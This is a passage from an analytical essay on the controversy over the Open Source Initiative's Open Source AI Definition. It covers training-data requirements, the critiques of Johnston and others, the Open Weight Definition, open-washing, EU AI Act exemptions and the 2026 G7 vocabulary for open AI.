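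Wade had proposed an exception for developers with a legitimate reason to withhold data. He withdrew it in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* because he had concluded that an exception for the 0.1% of cases that deserved one would let the other 99.9% claim it too. He thought medical models whose developers had such a reason should go by another name.

### One model under three rules

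Suppose a developer trains a model to write radiology reports. Its training data is 70% openly licensed text, 20% public web pages and 10% confidential hospital records. The developer could retrain the model without some of this data.

| Rule | All the data | Without the hospital records | Open text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Johnston's rule | Fails | Passes while the web pages stay available | Passes |
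| Strict open-data rule | Fails | Fails | Passes |

To meet OSAID 1.0, the developer must publish the code and weights, list the web pages, and describe all the data, including the hospital records. The FAQ would also require the developer to share the open text.

The hospital records are only a tenth of the data, but they may account for most of the model's ability in radiology. A model trained without them might satisfy Johnston but be useless to a hospital. A model trained on all the data could also fail OSI's test if no skilled person could assemble comparable records and build an equivalent system.

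### Would a stricter definition leave anything to certify?

OSI and Johnston both relied on the analyst Stephen O'Grady. O'Grady found the draft inadequate, but he wrote in RedMonk's *AI Conundrums* (2024) that requiring all the training data was "arguably equally problematic". Data sets the size of the internet are hard to host, and developers often do not know whether they may legally release them. He also feared that companies would give up on a standard they could not meet and call their models open source anyway, as Meta already did. He quoted Julia Ferraioli, an experienced open-source advocate, who had written that requiring the data would mean "a definition for which few existing systems qualify".

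According to Johnston, OSI put Ferraioli's phrase on its slides and added that such systems would also be "less powerful and limited to specific domains". He complained that OSI was using Ferraioli's words against her own position, since she wanted the data released. He was right, but O'Grady had already used the phrase to make much the same point as OSI. Johnston, too, was selective, quoting O'Grady's view that the freedoms require a full release but omitting the warning that a tight definition might drive companies away.

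O'Grady has since reconsidered. For RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), he looked at 40 prominent models with available weights. None qualified as open-source AI, even under a G7 definition that lets developers withhold the data, because none came with the full training code. O'Grady now suspects that people who argued that nobody would use too strict a definition were mistaken in "assuming that that was a bad thing".

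His survey weakens OSI's practical case. OSI made the data optional so that powerful open-source systems could exist, but the leading models still do not qualify. Requiring the data as well would not have disqualified any of those 40.

### Recent models released with their data

One participant in an early forum thread, *Training data access*, predicted that requiring open data would leave few open-source models beyond "toy examples or research models of limited practical interest". Several models from 2025 and 2026 now make it possible to check that prediction.

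Ai2 (2025), an American non-profit research institute, released Olmo 3 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with its full training set of 5.9 trillion tokens. Ai2 considers the larger reasoning model competitive with Qwen 3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released without its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists download links for the data behind the updated version, Olmo 3.1, so hosting data on this scale is evidently possible.

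Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, trained a model on 7.1 trillion tokens from open collections. It has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them for each token, so it takes little compute to run. It averaged 73.2 on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and following instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 72.0, and two small models released without their data, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, scored 70.5 and 69.7.

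The largest example comes from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens and added 2 to 4 trillion for this one. Anyone can download all the data sets. The developers left out restrictively licensed material, and if a website had opted out of data collection, they removed its pages even from older archives. The smaller model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including those released only as weights. But Xu and colleagues write that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". Users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading Apertus, which could conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

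The forum prediction was therefore too pessimistic. Developers of small models, at least, can release their training data and still match other models of similar size. Nobody has yet released the training data for a model that rivals the best. O'Grady left OLMo out of his survey because it was not competitive enough with the models he was tracking.

It is harder to tell whether these models would meet a strict open-data rule, because a data set's licence covers only what its compilers own. Wade gave the example of a mathematics collection from researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It has an open licence, but its 24 million web documents came from Common Crawl. *The Common Pile v0.1* is a better test because its developers included only works in the public domain or openly licensed by their copyright holders. They concluded that such text is enough to train a capable language model.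 At roughly four bytes per token, their 8 terabytes come to about 2 trillion tokens, or an eighth of what the first Apertus models used. That share is small, but larger than the "tiny fraction" OSI described.

Much of this work depends on outside funding. In 2025, Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build fully open AI. A company that sees its data as a commercial advantage has less reason to publish it, whatever OSI requires.

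Johnston's rule would probably exclude few of the general language models that OSI's definition admits, since developers who publish their full training code tend to publish their data too. It would mainly burden medicine and other fields that depend on confidential records. A model that detects bone cancer has to be trained on scans of patients, whereas a language model can do without any particular website.

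## Does the definition legitimise open-washing?

Open-washing means presenting a product as more open than it is. Johnston thought the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) would encourage it. He argued that companies already call restricted models open source, that the definition lets a developer who hides training data use the term legitimately, and that if the term comes to mean less for AI, it will mean less for ordinary software too.

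Both sides accept that open-washing is common. Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), told the Financial Times that Meta was polluting the term "open source" by applying it to Llama. In *Text of the keynote at All Things Open*, he said OSI had to write a definition "lest someone else would do it for us". Supporters on All Things Open saw the definition as the remedy for open-washing. They argued that the lack of a clear standard had let companies market models as open source under licences that restrict their use.

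### Johnston's essay on OSI's competence

Johnston published *The OSI lacks competence to define Open Source AI* on 15 October 2024, thirteen days before version 1.0 of the definition came out. The New Stack reported that he accused the Open Source Initiative of forcing through a redefinition "that everybody else hates". He warned that a weak definition would leave open-source developers "crowded out by opaque open-washed offerings from commercial vendors". "Everybody else" was an exaggeration, since at least 20 organisations had endorsed the definition by early December.

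He also complained that none of OSI's ten board members claimed AI expertise in their profiles. Tesio copied two passages of the essay to an Italian mailing list. One was a forum post that OSI had removed. Its author argued that people who could not build AI could not define open-source AI, and compared OSI's consultations with Google, Meta and Microsoft to asking Microsoft in 1998 how to define open source.

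In a Hacker News discussion, one reader saw nothing wrong with a board seeking outside expertise. Johnston replied that OSI had a very loose idea of who counts as an expert, and quoted a principle of co-design that "everyone is an expert based on their own lived experience".

That is a reasonable criticism of the method, but the working groups included people who build language models. The Open Source Initiative estimates that 31% of its volunteers were developers of open-source AI. A board without AI expertise could still adopt a good definition.

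The other passage Tesio copied is more useful because it addresses the definition itself. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition (OSD) and co-founded OSI, argued there that the OSD already works for AI if people apply it to both the software and the training data. He considered the data source code.

### The petition to keep the old definition

In early November 2024, Slashdot's *New 'Open Source AI Definition' Criticized for Not Opening Training Data* publicised a petition to define open source "solely by the Open Source Definition version 1.9". The petition allowed for changes only with clear community consensus. The reader who sent in the story, "samj", was almost certainly Johnston. Slashdot described samj as a long-time Debian developer who volunteered on Kwaai's pAI-OS project, and Johnston had used the same name on OSI's forum.

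OSI did not answer the petition there. Slashdot printed long extracts from OSI's FAQ instead.

The petition would not have stopped open-washing on its own. The OSD requires source code but does not mention training data, so anyone who rejected Perens's reading could release weights alone under an approved licence, as OpenAI did with Whisper, and call the model open source. The OSAID rules out calling such a release open source.

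### Has a model with hidden data earned the name?

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) best answer to Johnston is its 2024 review, which Pythia and OLMo passed and Llama 2 and Grok failed. OSI says BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the licences. The developers who released their training code had also released their data, so the review contains no example of a secretive company gaining the label.

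However, OSI says these results are "not certifications of any kind". The volunteers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, so they never tested the final wording. LLM360 assessed its own models, Amber and CrystalCoder, which also passed.

Pythia is the closest example of a model that could keep the open-source label without its data. The Open Source Initiative designed the test partly to see whether the definition could include Pythia, whose data set faced a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. If that data became unavailable, Pythia could still qualify by describing it, but would lose the label under Johnston's public-data compromise. Keeping the label would hardly be open-washing, because Pythia's developers did not hide the data.

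More recent models give the same impression. Stephen O'Grady's 2026 survey for RedMonk found no open-source AI among 40 prominent models with available weights, though some were borderline cases. IBM had published detailed documentation of its training but not the code. DeepSeek had released code for reinforcement learning, one stage of training, but not for the whole process. Both would fail OSI's definition because of the missing code, however they handled data.

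A company that wants to keep its data secret would also have reason to avoid the label, because it would have to publish its filtering code and a complete account of where the data came from, which could help a copyright holder sue. A hospital with confidential scans is a more plausible candidate for the label. It could explain openly what it was withholding and why, so few people would call it deceptive, and the dispute would be over the right name for its model.

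The definition is more vulnerable to abuse in its enforcement. OSI does not review individual systems, so a company could publish a sparse description, call it complete and use the label without any ruling from OSI.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has also encouraged people to expect more than the definition guarantees. Its chair, Tracy Hinds, told The New Stack that the preferred form for modification includes "the data itself, unless it's illegal to distribute", a rule that appears in the FAQ but not in the definition. A buyer who relied on her statement could wrongly assume that a developer had released all the data the law permits. This is the strongest support for Johnston's second claim, although OSI could fix the problem by adding the rule to the definition.

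### Endorsers and critics

Supporters mostly compared the definition with what companies were already doing. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* endorsed it on the day of its release. Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, said the definition went further than many "ostensibly Open Source models", according to The New Stack. But Bdeir described the data rule using the phrase "same or similar data", which OSI had already dropped.

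In the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations*, Alex Gleason of the software project Soapbox wrote that corporations were trying to co-opt the "open" label and that clear definitions were the first step in resisting them. Bloomberg was more guarded, supporting OSI's "initial efforts to begin establishing a clearer definition". *On the current definition of Open Source AI* gives another argument for the compromise, that a workable definition cannot require "potentially illegal acts with data".

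An organisation could endorse the definition without accepting its data rule as sufficient. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body that sets standards for open technology, was among the initial endorsers but planned to keep requiring open training data under its own standard. OSI allows this, describing the definition in its FAQ as a baseline to which others may add requirements.

The Free Software Foundation, which maintains the older Free Software Definition, took a stricter view. It told The New Stack that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless all its training data gave users the four freedoms. It accepted that there can be moral reasons to withhold medical records, and that using a non-free diagnostic tool might then be "ethically excusable". Hospitals could therefore use such a tool, but it would still not count as free.

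In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Johnston that the industry was subverting the term. But he granted that OSI "has a point" about data that developers cannot legally share, and he wanted another definition for partially open models.

### Would the damage spread to software?

Johnston argued in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* that redefining the term for AI would damage the whole open-source ecosystem. Perens agreed, telling The New Stack that the OSAID "dilutes the Open Source brand" and that someone might next write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the rights that companies find troublesome. He worried that there might eventually be one definition per company.

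Bradley Kuhn, policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, wrote that the OSAID "erodes" the meaning of open source, and announced that he would run for OSI's board to get it repealed. Unlike Johnston, he also argued that software activists should not decide alone what is ethical or open in other fields, and he asked where the painters, novelists and musicians had been during the drafting. Many of them might oppose a rule that made developers republish their work.

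These warnings about software are predictions, and none of these critics pointed to a company that had used the OSAID to loosen the meaning of open-source software. OSI kept the OSAID separate from the OSD. Johnston overstated the opposition when he told The New Stack that Debian had already rejected the definition. Some Debian developers had called for a resolution, but the project never voted on one.

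FOSS Force (2025) reported a year later that Perens and Amanda Brock, chief executive of the non-profit OpenUK, still opposed the definition. Perens was working on a scheme in which wealthy users would pay developers. He doubted that OSI would become a respected source on data governance, because people already trusted others more in that field.

### Johnston's Open Weight Definition

Johnston's alternative was to give models released without their training data another name. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker had already called for a standard for open weights in *Toward an Open Weights Definition* (2023). She wanted to leave privacy, human rights and the clearance of training data out of it for the time being.

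Johnston's group announced its draft on 22 January 2025 at the Paris Open Source AI Summit. OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* says its drafters changed as little of the OSD as possible, to avoid confusion and make the new text easier to accept. Anyone may use and share an open-weight model for any purpose without asking permission, so a company that restricts who may use its model could not call it open weight either.

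The Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025) acknowledges that it does not guarantee the freedoms to study and modify. Users can observe a model's outputs and fine-tune it, but they cannot retrain the model from scratch or fully remove data it has learned from. The Alliance calls this "an acceptable compromise" for many applications.

Brock welcomed the draft. She told Bridgwater (2025), in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*, that it made more sense to define the openness of each component than of AI as a whole. She said that a legal barrier to a developer releasing data is "irrelevant to any attempt to define openness".

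The draft has two weaknesses. It reserves "open source" for models whose data is available and "appropriately licensed", which seems stricter than the public-data compromise Johnston had offered three months earlier. The draft also has only one label for everything below open source, so a hospital that published its code, its weights and a full description of its patient data would get the same label as a company that published only its weights.

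Like Johnston, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues in its article on open weights that weights alone "fall short" of what people need to use, study, modify and share a system. The article credits Meeker with an earlier definition and does not mention Johnston's. OSI says open weights may be adequate for low-stakes uses but are insufficient for healthcare, where accountability requires understanding the data, yet healthcare is also its main reason for letting developers withhold data.

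Johnston presented the definition again on 11 February, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. In the Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* (2025), he offered it to companies "not yet willing or able to provide the training data". The group had promised a final version for the summit, but the repository still labelled the text "Draft v0.1" in March 2026.

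### What EU law counts as open source

In the European Union, the open-source label can affect a developer's legal duties. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the AI Act exempts some open-source developers because it recognises the value of open source for research, innovation and growth. Lawmakers wrote these exemptions before OSI had a definition. An OSI policy employee who had worked on them for the EU recalled in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that "nobody knew what Open Source AI meant" at the time.

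The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different systems. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or prohibited. The law firm Orrick calls this exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with full or partial exemptions for open-source releases, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer can then skip most of the technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This exemption does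 not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it forbids commercial use or imposes restrictions above a certain number of users. Developers also cannot claim the exemption for a model they charge for. But neither the Act nor the guidelines require them to release the training data or training code.

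Many models that OSI and Johnston would both call open weight therefore count as open source under EU law. A company can get the exemption without meeting the OSAID, so OSI did not create this advantage for developers who withhold their data. A stricter OSAID would remove it only if regulators adopted the stricter definition.

### The labels in 2026

On 29 May 2026, digital ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a shared vocabulary for open AI. The G7 (2026) document is not binding. The ministers described openness as a spectrum and named open-washing as a practice to avoid. The table compares their four labels with the two earlier definitions.

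| Label | Training code | Training data | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Required | Complete description | Not allowed |
| Open Weight Definition | Not required | Not required | Not allowed |
| G7: Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | All of it | Not allowed |
| G7: Open Source AI | Required | All of it, unless sharing is impossible | Not allowed |
| G7: Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Not allowed |
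| G7: Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Allowed |

The G7 lets developers of "Open Source AI" withhold data only where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible", and they must then describe what is missing. They cannot withhold it just to protect a commercial secret. This is close to the rule OSI put in its FAQ but left out of the OSAID. It is less strict than Johnston wanted, because a model trained on confidential medical records could still qualify.

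OSI helped draft the document over three months. It acknowledges that the ministers' criteria restrict the exceptions more tightly than its own definition does (Open Source Initiative, 2026), but it has left that definition at version 1.0. OSI had planned for a committee to review the definition every quarter, and Maffulli wrote as he was leaving that it "must continue to evolve" (Open Source Initiative, *Keep changing*). However, OSI announced no new version on its forum between February and September 2026. It is now setting up a fellowship to build consensus on what an AI system must offer to be called open source.

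Johnston's draft has had little visible influence, and the G7 document does not mention it. His broader idea of a separate name for models released without their data has done much better. O'Grady found that half of the 40 models in his survey for RedMonk met the G7's criteria for open weights, and the other half had restrictive licences. He called adoption of OSI's definition "minimal" and thought the G7 had in effect made "open weights" the standard term. He also thought that if companies used that term, "open source" might keep its meaning for software, as Johnston wanted.

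The Open Source Initiative (OSI) writes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Half of the ten most-used models in a recent Mozilla report have an OSI-approved licence, but OSI warns that this does not mean they meet its definition. Some governments may also treat the two categories alike. OSI reports in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that officials in Washington were considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at both.
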